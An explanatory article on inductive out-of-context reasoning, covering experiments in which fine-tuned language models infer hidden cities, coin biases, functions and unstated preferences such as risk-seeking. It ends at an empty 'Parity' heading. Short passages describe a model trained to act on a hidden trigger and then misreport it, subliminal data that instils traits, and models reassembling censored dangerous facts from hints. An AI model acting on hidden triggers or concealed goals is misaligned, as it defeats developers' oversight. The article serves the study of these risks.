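# How language models infer hidden facts and unstated objectives from scattered fine-tuning examples

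## What does it mean to infer something that no training example states?

Inductive out-of-context reasoning is a language model's ability to infer a fact or rule from many training examples, none of which states it, and to use it later without those examples in the prompt. For example, a model might train on thousands of distances between an unnamed city and other places, then answer that the city is Paris. In related experiments, the training examples are choices that reflect a hidden preference, such as choices between a gamble and a sure payment, with no reasons given. Researchers then test whether the model can describe the preference and whether it acts on it elsewhere.

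Researchers study this ability partly because it matters for AI safety. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), who defined it in *Connecting the Dots*, were concerned with censoring training data. A developer can delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training text and still leave scattered hints, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. If a model can combine the hints, deletion protects less than it seems to. Preferences raise a similar worry, since someone who reads thousands of innocuous choices one at a time may not notice the goal they reflect.

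### Learning through the weights and learning from the prompt

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it builds an answer one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, from which it learns subjects such as geography and arithmetic. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

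Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt x with a target completion y. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes fine-tuning as updating the pretrained weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, with ΔΦ chosen to maximize the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over every example and every token position t. Training therefore aims to make the target tokens more probable given what comes before them. No term in this sum rewards stating a hidden fact or having a goal. If either appears after fine-tuning, it is a by-product of getting better at predicting the completions.

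Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, and LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual economy. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Take one weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, which turns an input x into W₀x. LoRA has the model compute

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

where B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, α is a scaling constant, and r, the rank, is a small number. B starts out as all zeros, so the model begins fine-tuning exactly as it was. Only A and B change, which cuts the count of trainable numbers from dk to r(d + k). For a square matrix 12,288 on a side, the width of GPT-3's layers, a rank of 1 means 24,576 trainable numbers in place of about 151 million. At that rank B is a single column, and whatever the input, the addition is some multiple of that column. This leaves little room for building a new skill, so anything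 a rank-1 addition achieves must lean heavily on what pretraining left behind.

The quantities x and h in the formula are activations, the intermediate values that a model computes while it processes a particular prompt. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, and activations do not. (Researchers can also shift activations directly, by adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector.)

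In-context learning changes only a model's activations, not its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task into GPT-3's prompt and had the model continue the pattern. The model does not retain what it learned from the examples once they are removed from the prompt.

A language model may be able to draw an inference from text in its prompt but not after fine-tuning on the same text. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, working mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used sentences about invented celebrities that gave the name before the description. With the sentences in its prompt, the model could go from description back to name almost without error, but after plain fine-tuning on them it scored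 near zero. Fine-tuning did somewhat better when the fact belonged to a larger set of related facts. Overall, the results suggest that models learn rather literally from fine-tuning, so it is not at all obvious that fine-tuning on fragments should teach a model anything the fragments don't state.

### A hidden fact, formally

Treutlein and colleagues start from a latent variable z, a hidden quantity that can take any value in some set Z. One function, φ_T, generates training documents from it:

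d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

Another function, φ_E, generates test questions:

Q ~ φ_E(z)

The researchers fine-tune a model on the documents, then ask it the questions with no training documents in the prompt. The questions must be out-of-distribution, meaning they differ in form from the documents. They must also be impossible to answer well without having learned z from the training data. The ability is "inductive" because the model infers z from many documents together, and "out-of-context" because those documents appear only in training.

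In the hidden-city task, z is the identity of a city, Paris, which appears in the data only as "City 50337", a label with random digits. φ_T produces statements of distance and compass direction between City 50337 and known cities, for instance that Sydney is 16,900 km away. The distances include some noise, and known cities within 2,000 km are left out because they could reveal the answer. φ_E produces different kinds of questions, such as what country City 50337 is in or what people commonly eat there. The model must answer without chain of thought (writing out intermediate steps). To answer the food question correctly, it must infer the city's identity from the distances taken together and use knowledge of French cooking that it can only have from pretraining.

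### A hidden objective, in the same terms

The same notation works for preferences with little change. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invent characters with random tastes. One of them, "Macbeth", is choosing between flats that differ in five attributes, including ceiling height and floor area. For each attribute i, Macbeth has a weight ωᵢ, which the researchers draw at random between −100 and +100. Macbeth takes whichever option o has the larger total Σ ωᵢoᵢ, where oᵢ is the option's score on attribute i after rescaling. Suppose only two attributes count, with a weight of 60 on ceiling height and −10 on quiet. A flat that scores 0.9 on ceiling height and 0.2 on quiet totals 52, and one that scores 0.3 and 0.8 totals 10, so Macbeth takes the first.

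The fine-tuning data contain the pairs of flats and Macbeth's picks, but not the weights. So z is the list of weights (ω₁, …, ω₅), φ_T(z) yields choice data, and φ_E(z) yields questions such as how heavily Macbeth weighs ceiling height. Common sense doesn't help answer these questions, because Macbeth is as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them.

An implicit objective is a value of z that would explain the choices in the training data but is not stated in them. The term describes the data. Whether anything inside the fine-tuned model corresponds to the objective is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

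Preferences can also be much coarser than five numbers. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues that Plunkett and colleagues take as their starting point, the training choices consistently favour risk, for example a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, and z is the disposition to take the gamble. In the other cases, a model can attach what it learns to a label such as "City 50337" or "Macbeth". The risk data contain no such label and show only how the model itself is to answer, so if z attaches to anything, it attaches to the model.

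### Predicting, verbalising and adopting

People often speak of a model having "learned" the hidden fact or goal, and the word covers achievements that need separate tests.

A fine-tuned model may simply have become good at new examples of the kind it was trained on. For instance, it may estimate the distance from City 50337 to a city that was not in the data, or choose between two new flats as Macbeth would. This is prediction, meaning success on fresh draws from φ_T(z), and training directly rewards it. Prediction is weak evidence that the model has inferred z, because a model could interpolate between remembered distances without ever connecting the label "City 50337" with Paris.

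Verbalisation means stating z in words when asked, without having been trained to state it. Treutlein and colleagues, for example, ask a model what City 50337 is after fine-tuning it on no questions that ask for the city's name. Plunkett and colleagues test the verbalisation of preferences separately from prediction. They have the fine-tuned model make new choices and use logistic regression to estimate the preference weights it is using. In separate conversations, they ask the model to state those weights, then compare its answers with the estimates. Because choices and reports never share a prompt, the model cannot infer its preferences from its own recent answers.

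A model can learn a behavior well and still do poorly on questions about that behavior. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B to make risky choices when the prompt contained a trigger and safe choices otherwise. The fine-tuned model was close to 100% accurate on new choices of the same kind, but it did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had such a trigger.

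Even when a model describes itself accurately, it can be unclear where the description comes from. Plunkett and colleagues concede that training on risky choices may teach a model both to take risks and to call itself risk-seeking, without the model inspecting its own tendency to take risks.

Adoption means acting on an inferred objective in situations unlike the training examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which training a model to give bird names from the 19th century led it to act as though it belonged to the 19th century in general. Hidden facts have no exact counterpart to adoption, because a model that names a typical dish of City 50337 is using a fact while its behaviour is otherwise unchanged. Adoption and verbalisation can also occur separately. A model could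 report Macbeth's tastes perfectly without those tastes affecting the advice it gives in its own name, and a model that had become bolder in general might be unable to describe the change accurately.

### Where the term came from, and whether it is reasoning

The phrase "out-of-context" is older than the definition with z. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used it for learning that requires a model to connect separate training documents. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, then put the sentence linking a string to a person in one document and questions about the string in others. They also said that a model has "internalised" a statement to the extent that it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that has internalised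 "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" will direct a tourist looking for the tower to Rome.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrowed the phrase "out of context" and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. It occurs when a training document influences a model's output even though seeing the link between the document and the prompt requires a real understanding of both. In their best-known example, some training documents state that a fictitious company, Latent AI, makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and others state that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt asks, in English, how Latent AI's chatbot would respond to a question about the weather, and the correct response is in German. Models failed such tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, but partly succeeded when hundreds of paraphrases of each description were added to the training data.

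In that work, the training data explicitly stated every fact the model needed. Treutlein and colleagues instead used training data that contained only evidence for a fact, without stating it.

Owain Evans, a co-author of both studies, had already extended the idea from logical deduction to statistical inference, such as fitting a distribution to samples, in a December 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*. Evans (2026), *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short primer, defines the term more broadly than Berglund and colleagues did, to cover any case in which a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in the context window. The reasoning may happen during training or in the forward pass, the computation that leads from the prompt to the next token. For example, a model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" when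 asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born has presumably combined two facts in the forward pass. Evans is more cautious about the inductive kind, and suggests only that in certain cases the model may do part of the reasoning during training, as it finds a way to compress the data. Evans also grants that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned or just remembered the answer.

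A sceptic can argue that the model only strengthens an association, without doing anything that resembles reasoning. Pretraining has already given the model a concept of Paris and the ability to talk about it. Each distance example slightly strengthens the connection between "City 50337" and that concept, and after thousands of examples the connection is strong. Wang and colleagues favour a similar hypothesis, in which fine-tuning steers the model towards a representation it already had. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, go further and define the ability as deducing implications by associating concepts, whether or not the concepts are causally linked. They attribute models' false inferences after fine-tuning to the same mechanism. If they are right, "reasoning" overstates what the model does. The definition with z still applies, because it tests what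 a model can do after fine-tuning, regardless of how the model came to do it.

It is also broad enough to cover both bodies of evidence, and researchers have mostly used it that way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) counts inferring a latent value and describing one's own trained behaviour as two examples of the same thing. Evans's primer lists learning hidden functions next to "inductive persona learning", its name for what happens with the risky choices. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also treats such self-description as a form of out-of-context reasoning.

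Inferring a hidden fact and taking on an unstated goal can be grouped under one heading, but they may not share a mechanism. In the city task, training rewards correct distances and never rewards the word "Paris", so naming the city takes a step beyond anything the model practised. Training on risky choices rewards the choices themselves, so a model might keep taking risks in new settings out of something like habit, without ever having identified risk as what the examples had in common. On the other hand, if fine-tuning works by finding an existing concept that makes the data easy to predict, it may hardly matter whether that concept is a place or a preference, and the two could be a single ability.

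## How can examples that say little on their own identify a hidden fact or goal?

One coin flip is almost no evidence about whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, but a thousand flips are enough to tell. This follows from Bayes' rule, which applies equally to distances from an unnamed city or somebody's choices between flats. The rule measures how much evidence a training set contains, and so sets a limit on what any learner could infer from it.

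### Adding up log-odds

Suppose the latent variable z has two candidate values, z₁ and z₂. A reasoner starts with some odds between them, P(z₁)/P(z₂). Each training example d then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, P(d | z₁)/P(d | z₂), which is how many times more probable the example is under z₁ than under z₂. If the examples are independent given z, the ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

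log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [P(dᵢ | z₁) / P(dᵢ | z₂)]

A ratio of 1.03 is nearly worthless once. Repeated a thousand times, it turns even odds into about seven trillion to one.

In fine-tuning, the summed log-likelihood ratio is also exactly the difference in total score between a model that predicts as if z₁ were true and one that predicts as if z₂ were true. Training therefore favours the better-supported hypothesis, provided the model can represent it. However, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) doesn't compare hypotheses one by one, and it can also improve the score in other ways, such as memorising examples.

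In the coin task of *Connecting the Dots*, each training document is a short Python snippet that flips one of four coins with meaningless names, such as KLS, followed by the outcome. Two of the coins are fair. The other two are biased, one toward heads and the other equally toward tails. The favored side has a 70% chance of coming up in half of the training runs and an 80% chance in the rest. One of the test questions is whether a given coin's bias is 70% or 80%.

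Say KLS lands heads 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 8/7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. From even odds, a single head raises the probability of 0.8 from 50% to 53%, and a single tail lowers it to 40%. Tails count for more but come up less often, and on average a flip adds

0.8 × ln(8/7) + 0.2 × ln(2/3) ≈ 0.026

to the log-odds. The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones. Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, so getting there takes roughly 85 flips on average.

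The researchers give a higher figure, at least 122 flips for 90% confidence, because they use a stricter criterion. They looked for the smallest fixed number of flips at which the best cutoff on the number of heads errs less than 10% of the time, averaged over both biases. No other decision rule can do better on average with the same number of flips. For a 5% error rate, the number rises to 200. After 85 flips, the log-odds average 2.2 nats but have a standard deviation of about 2.0, so picking the likelier bias at that point would be wrong about 14% of the time.

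The training set contained 1,500 flips of each coin. That many flips provide almost 39 nats of evidence, or odds of more than 10¹⁶ to 1, so a shortage of evidence can't explain the models' low accuracy on this question.

Other questions about the same coin need far less evidence. Telling an 80% coin from a fair one at odds of 9 to 1 takes about 11 flips, and telling whether it lands heads 80% of the time or tails 80% of the time takes about three. A model that used only a small part of its evidence could therefore get the direction of the bias right and still be unsure of its size.

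Prior odds matter too, and in a language model they come from pretraining. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models tended to identify it as Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby places in Turkey. The two cities are about 350 km apart, so weighing the distances properly would soon have ruled out Istanbul. The researchers avoided the problem by using only very well-known cities.

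### Choices as evidence

Applying the same method to choices requires a probability for each choice given z. The usual formula is the logit choice rule. For two options A and B with utilities U_A and U_B,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)/τ))

so the log-odds of choosing A are the utility gap divided by τ, a measure of noise. When τ is large, choices are close to random. As τ approaches zero, the chooser almost always takes the better option, however small the gap.

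Language models choose tokens in the same way. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The difference between two tokens' logits, divided by the sampling temperature, is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) use this to infer preferences from models that must answer "A" or "B". All twelve models they tested on choices between investment portfolios were risk-averse to some degree. If that holds more widely, a developer who trains a model to take gambles is training against the model's prior.

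For gambles, let the utility of an amount x be x^(1−r), with r below 1. At r = 0 the chooser cares only about expected value. Positive values of r mean aversion to risk, and negative values mean a taste for it. Now suppose someone prefers a 50% chance of 100 to a sure 40. Ignoring noise, this requires

½ × 100^(1−r) > 40^(1−r)

which means that 1 − r is greater than ln 2 / ln 2.5, and so r is below about 0.24. That is weak evidence of risk-seeking. The gamble is worth 50 on average, so an expected-value maximiser would take it, and so would somebody slightly averse to risk. If the sure payment is 60, the same calculation puts r below about −0.36. The chooser has given up 10 in expected value in order to gamble, which already shows risk-seeking.

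With noise, each choice shifts the odds without ruling anything out. Suppose the chooser applies the logit rule, with τ = 10, to the gap between the sure payment and the sure amount it would value equally with the gamble. That amount is 50 for an expected-value maximiser and about 71 for a risk-seeker with r = −1. Taking the gamble over a sure 40 has a probability of 0.96 for the risk-seeker and 0.73 for the maximiser, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Over a sure 60, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.27, and the ratio is 2.8. Three choices against 60 are enough to pass 9 to 1, whereas it takes nine against 40. (The example measures utility in money because, as Buchanan and Foster warn, a logit rule applied directly to this type of utility function can fail to identify r.)

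Almost every example in a set of risky choices can reveal the objective. Wang and colleagues note that the examples don't label the risky option. Anyone who reads "50% chance" next to "guaranteed" can still tell which it is. Bozoukov and colleagues also study models trained on insecure code, such as C programs with memory leaks. There too, one example is nearly enough for a competent reader. In their remaining task, a game named Make Me Say, the model learns to steer a conversation so that the other player says a target word, such as "ring", which the model itself must avoid. A single conversation suggests several candidates for the word, and a few more conversations narrow them down.

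The choices of the invented characters in Plunkett and colleagues are much less revealing. When Macbeth chooses one flat over another, the choice shows only that a weighted sum of their differences on five attributes is positive. If the two flats differ by equal amounts on all five attributes after rescaling, and Macbeth takes the one with higher ceilings, the probability that Macbeth likes high ceilings rises from 50% to about 66%, since any of the other four attributes could account for the choice. The model has to estimate all five weights from only 50 choices per character in the fine-tuning data. Macbeth's choices are also free of noise, so a slight preference for one flat produces the same data as a strong one. Learning how strongly Macbeth feels about ceilings therefore requires comparing many choices to see what Macbeth gives up for higher ceilings.

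Researchers can also build preference data in which no individual example is visibly connected to the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that takes ordinary pairs of chosen and rejected responses and scores each pair by how much a hidden instruction would raise a model's log-odds of preferring the chosen response. This score is closely related to the log-likelihood ratio. Training a model on pairs selected by this score gives it the trait, even if it is unrelated to the model used for scoring.

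### How much aggregation each task demands

The other tasks in *Connecting the Dots* fall between these extremes. In the functions task, each example gives one input and one output of an unnamed function. If f(19) = 6, then f might divide by 3 and round down, or subtract 13. A second pair, f(30) = 10, rules out the subtraction. Two or three pairs are enough to identify most simple functions.

Each distance to the hidden city includes an error of up to 200 km and is then rounded to the nearest 100 km, so it places the city in a ring about 500 km wide. Two rings typically cross in two places, a third rules out one of them, and a few more distinguish Paris from nearby cities. In a variant of the functions task, the examples come from two functions, neither named in the data. Each document shows three input-output pairs from one of the two, which is usually enough to recognise it, and five documents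 have a 94% chance of including both.

The parity task works differently. There are eight hidden variables, each 0 or 1, and a training example shows whether the sum of four to six of them is odd or even. As long as the others are unknown, each variable in the sum is still as likely to be 1 as 0. The likelihood ratio for any one variable is therefore exactly 1. Its logarithm is 0, so adding the logarithms across examples provides no evidence about that variable. The evidence bears only on combinations, so a reasoner has to treat the examples as simultaneous equations. However, the same variable can appear more than once in a sum, and repeats cancel in pairs. If the three lengths are equally common, about 6% of the examples reduce to a single variable and give its value directly.

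The table ranks the tasks by roughly how many examples an ideal reasoner would need, assuming it already knows what type of answer to look for.

| Task | Examples needed | How the examples combine |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices (sure payment above the gamble's average), insecure code | 1 to 3 | Each points the same way |
| Single function | 2 or 3 | Each eliminates candidates |
| Hidden city | 3 to 6 | Rings overlap |
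| Two unnamed functions | About 5 | Documents fall into two groups |
| Parity of eight variables | About 10 | Joint solution |
| Five attribute weights | A few dozen | Joint estimate |
| Coin bias of 0.7 or 0.8 | At least 122 | Count of heads |

A task that needs more examples isn't always harder. The coin question needs the most data, but a reasoner only has to keep a running count of heads. Parity needs a tenth as many examples, but it can't be solved by keeping a running count for each variable.

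The ranking affects how to compare hidden facts with hidden objectives. Experiments on hidden facts cover most of the table, while the best-known experiments on hidden objectives, which use risky choices and insecure code, are in the top row. It is notable that a model calls itself risk-seeking after training on risky choices, but the model hardly had to combine evidence to do so. Attribute weights are a much better test of whether models can combine evidence about a preference.

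### What choices cannot identify

Some features of an objective, such as the scale of utility, cannot be inferred from any number of choices. A Macbeth with weights of 60 and −10 makes exactly the same choices as one with weights of 30 and −5, so we cannot tell from the data whether a character cares about everything intensely or mildly. If the choices are noisy, we can infer the size of a utility gap relative to the noise, but not either one separately. Buchanan and Foster can recover a model's risk aversion from sampled choices because it is a ratio in which the unknown scale cancels, but they can recover the scale itself only by fixing the temperature.

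Choices also cannot distinguish between objectives that predict the same choice in every training example. If each gamble in a dataset has a higher expected value than the sure payment beside it, "take risks" and "maximise expected value" fit equally well, and more examples of the same type won't help. Likewise, if the flats with high ceilings are always the large ones, nobody can tell which feature Macbeth values. Since the evidence doesn't favour any one of the objectives that fit, which one a model adopts depends on its prior and on how training works.

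When decisions unfold over time, even more possible goals fit the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent whose actions affect which situations it meets later. They assume that the agent gets some benefit from keeping its choices random, so it takes every action with positive probability. Even an observer who knows those probabilities exactly cannot determine the agent's rewards, because whatever long-run values the observer assigns to the situations, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the behaviour. An action may look attractive because it brings an immediate reward or because it leads to a better situation, and an observer who sees the agent in only one environment cannot tell which. Observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant.

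### Fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out rewards from behaviour. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, one method for solving this problem. At first sight, this suggests that every fine-tuned model infers the objective behind its training examples.

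The proof treats writing as a series of decisions. The situation s is the text so far, and the action a is the next token. Q(s, a) stands for the reward of that token plus the value of everything that follows, and V(s) is the log of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all tokens. A model that uses Q as its logits chooses tokens with log-probability

log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Inverse Q-learning looks for the Q that maximises the sum of Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) over the demonstrated text, minus V(s₀), the value at the start. Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) at each step turns every term into log π(aₜ | sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁). The V terms cancel between steps and the value at the end of the text is zero, which leaves only V(s₀), and the final subtraction removes it. The result is the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ), which fine-tuning maximises. The proof assumes that later tokens count as much as earlier ones and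 that the method places no extra penalty on the reward function.

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reached much the same conclusion by a different derivation. Li and colleagues also put the implicit reward to practical use. They scored each token by how much its log-probability had risen since the halfway point of fine-tuning, then trained the models further to earn high scores. The resulting models beat those that had only been fine-tuned in 55% to 67% of comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the researchers altered an arithmetic answer, the score dropped at the wrong digit.

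It doesn't follow that a fine-tuned model represents a goal, because the proof applies to any fine-tuning data, including coin flips. A model that has learned to predict heads 80% of the time has an implicit reward for printing "H" that exceeds the one for "T" by ln 4, or about 1.4, but this doesn't show that it has a goal of producing heads. The theorem of Cao and colleagues is more general. It shows that a reward function exists for any behaviour that gives every action some probability, and language models give every token some probability. Even a model that had only memorised its examples would have an implicit reward. The existence of the reward is therefore no evidence about what is inside the model, and more than one reward function fits the same behaviour.

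Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the language model's internal activations. They trained both on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The implicit rewards depended more on exact wording and usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately. Raising the implicit reward of one response could even lower that of another with the same meaning. A model pursuing a goal would presumably favor responses for their meaning, whatever their wording, so these results are a further reason for caution. But the implicit rewards did as well as the explicit ones, or better, when the subject changed to mathematics or code, so they are not purely superficial.

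## What did the experiments with hidden cities, coins and functions find?

*Connecting the Dots*, from June 2024, is the founding study of inductive out-of-context reasoning. Its five tasks are still the main evidence that a language model can infer a hidden fact from training examples and then put it into words. Treutlein and colleagues ran most of the experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and fewer on GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence that the ability exists than of how strong it is in current models.

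For each task, the researchers fine-tuned many copies of GPT-3.5 on separately generated data. They varied the wording of the examples so that the models would not overfit to one template. They had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they could not see the weights or the exact training procedure.

| Task | Training examples per model | GPT-3.5 models | What was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 25,225 distances and directions | 10 | The identities of five cities |
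| Functions | 96,000 Python snippets with their output | 10 | The definitions of 19 functions |
| Coins | 6,000 coin flips | 24 | The biases of four coins |
| Parity Learning | 32,000 odd-or-even sums | 10 | The values of eight variables |
| Mixture of Functions | 6,000 sets of three input-output pairs | 20 | Which two of five functions produced the data |

A model's score on a question is the probability it gives to the correct answer. When the answer is longer than one token, the researchers estimate this probability by sampling many answers.

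### Why a correct answer is not enough

Paris is a natural guess for any unnamed city, so a fine-tuned model might identify City 50337 as Paris without having learned anything from the distances. Comparing it with the original model doesn't show whether it learned from them. The original model has never seen the label and usually refuses to answer, so almost any fine-tuned model would beat its near-zero score.

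For most questions, the researchers therefore used a baseline with shuffled names. They kept the correct answer fixed and asked the same question about other labels. In the functions task, for example, they measured how often a model answers "x + 14" when asked about the function that is x + 14, and how often it gives the same answer when asked about other functions. A model that had learned the 19 definitions but not which label each belongs to would answer "x + 14" about 5% of the time (1 in 19) in both cases. Only a model that has linked the definition to the right label can give that answer more often for the correct function than for the others.

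This baseline can fall below chance when a model often gives irrelevant answers, so a score above it may still be poor.

The researchers checked the multiple-choice questions about cities differently, using the original model's score as the baseline, because that model will pick a letter when offered five options. It did suspiciously well when the wrong options were the countries nearest to the right one, because it tends to pick the country in the middle. So the researchers built the options around some other country. To ask about Paris, they offered Belgium's neighbours: the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

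### Hidden cities

Every model in the locations task learned about five places at once: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each, the training data covered distances and compass directions to 500 known cities, with five phrasings of every question. The data also included a few comparisons among the five hidden places.

The models' estimates of the hidden city's distance from known cities were off by 283 km on average, for cities that were at least 2,000 km away and not in the training data. Excluding refusals, the models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. They gave the right local dish a 57% probability when the four wrong options came from neighbouring countries, compared with 20% for random guessing.

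Every prompt, in both training and testing, began with a statement that the model worked for a GPS company that encodes cities as ID numbers, and that it had access to the cities' real names. This helped the model by establishing that "City 50337" stood for a real city, so it only had to work out which one.

Using famous cities also helped. The models could distinguish London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. London and Paris are about 340 km apart, roughly as far as Ankara and Istanbul, which the models confused, so imprecise distances can't fully explain the Ankara error. The models seem to choose the most famous city in roughly the right area.

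Their distance estimates also got worse for known cities less than 2,000 km from the hidden one, a range that the training data left out. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than those in the training data. But if a model first identified the hidden city as Paris and then recalled how far Paris is from Brussels, nearby cities should be no harder than distant ones. The model may be estimating distances in some other way, even when it can identify the city in response to other questions.

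### Functions

The functions task had more possible answers. Each of the 19 functions had a random six-letter name, and the inputs were whole numbers from −99 to 98. The functions included x + 14, −x, x/3 rounded down, the remainder when x is divided by 2, and a test of whether x is at least 3.

When asked for a definition, the models had to write a line of Python, which the researchers ran to check whether it computed the right function. The models could define most of the simple functions but struggled with ones that combined multiplication and addition, such as −5x + 3. They could also pick the name that matched a given definition and find an input that produced a given output.

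The last result is surprising because the training data always gave the input first, and models that learn a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other, as Lampinen and colleagues confirmed with invented celebrities. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that inverting a function is different because a model can use what it learned about inverses in pretraining. Once it has connected the label to "add 14", it can subtract 14 to undo this. No similar rule lets it reverse a link between a made-up name and a made-up description.

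The researchers repeated the experiment with a new set of functions that add or subtract constants, many of them in the hundreds, to check whether the models had done well just because functions like x + 14 are common in pretraining data. The models could still define functions such as x + 883. The pretraining data is unlikely to have included many worked examples of that function, although the models would certainly have been able to add 883 to a number.

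Combining two hidden functions was much harder. The researchers tested whether models could apply one function to the output of another, or add and subtract two outputs. Models couldn't do this without training on such combinations, so the researchers made them half of the training data, using only eight of the functions. No other test in the study involved training on the kind of question being tested. On the nine other functions that return numbers, the models beat the baseline by 6 percentage points at composition and 20 points at addition and subtraction. The researchers call this a weak ability, which seems right, since the models had trained on thousands of examples in the same format.

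Very similar functions could give very different results. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they seem to have learned that the function adds a small number without being able to say which. It is unclear why the results for the two functions differed. The functions' random names also caused some errors. When a name began with "py", a model sometimes replied with the kind of text that Python prints to identify a function in memory, as if asked to display the function rather than define it. The researchers warn that results for single functions are noisy and might change in another set of runs.

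### Can models define what they can compute?

If fine-tuning stored a single fact, such as "multiply by 1.75", and the model used it both to compute outputs and to describe the function, a model that had stored the wrong multiplier should make matching mistakes in both.

After publication, one of the researchers compared each model's accuracy on inputs outside the training range with how often it defined the function correctly. Across models and functions, the correlation was only about 0.16, so one measure accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other.

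He also examined one model's performance on 1.75x. It got 82% of the outputs right on inputs outside the training range, but the definitions he listed from it included 1.5x, 2x, 2.8x and 3.5x, and never 1.75x. Its outputs fitted the true function much better than its own definitions. Most of its mistakes were on inputs below the training range. In general, the models' errors on new inputs looked to him more like noise or calculation slips than consistent use of a wrong multiplier.

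This is evidence against a single stored latent variable that a model can easily use and report, but it doesn't rule out one that the model reads imperfectly. A model could represent "multiply by 1.75" correctly and still make an arithmetic slip on a large number, or print a memory address when asked for a definition. Either error would weaken the correlation. The correlation could also be weak because most models were nearly perfect on new inputs, leaving little variation in their scores. A better test would check whether the model's outputs match its wrong definitions across many cases. The researcher checked this for only one function in one model, and the outputs did not share the definition's error.

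### Coins

The programs in the coins task varied more than the hidden facts did. There were 15 programs, and each revealed the result of a single flip. Some printed the result, some reported whether a bet had succeeded, and some answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the coin had landed tails.

GPT-3.5 models learned which way a coin was biased. They beat the baseline when asked whether a coin was more or less likely to land heads, which of the four coins to use to get heads, and whether to bet 25 or 75 on heads. They couldn't tell the biased coins from the fair ones, although GPT-4 did this well. The models had 1,500 flips of each coin, far more than the 16 needed to tell an 80% coin from a fair one by the criterion that requires 122 to tell a 70% coin from an 80% one.

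In the study's most quoted result on coins, the researchers correctly classified 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models by whether they had trained on a coin with a 70% or an 80% bias. They did this by measuring how strongly each model preferred one answer over another. Asked whether a coin had landed heads 70 or 80 times out of 100, all the models preferred 80, but those trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly. The models' probabilities therefore carried information about the size of the bias, but a user who simply asked the question would have got "80" from either kind of model.

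The models likely scored low because they had learned the wrong biases. A model minimises its training loss by predicting heads as often as heads comes up. But models trained on a 70% coin predicted the favoured side about 82% of the time, and models trained on an 80% coin predicted it about 97% of the time. The researchers don't know why. Earlier training on human feedback may have already made the models overconfident, or OpenAI's service may do something undisclosed during fine-tuning.

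On this reading, a model that says "80" about a 70% coin is describing its own predictions quite accurately. To test this, the researchers rescored the answers against the biases the models had learned. GPT-3.5's score stayed the same on the multiple-choice question and fell on the task of writing the probability into a program. So overlearning can't fully explain the poor answers. It also doesn't explain why the models had trouble telling fair coins from biased ones, since a model that predicts heads 97% of the time for one coin and about half the time for another should easily be able to say which is biased.

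### Parity

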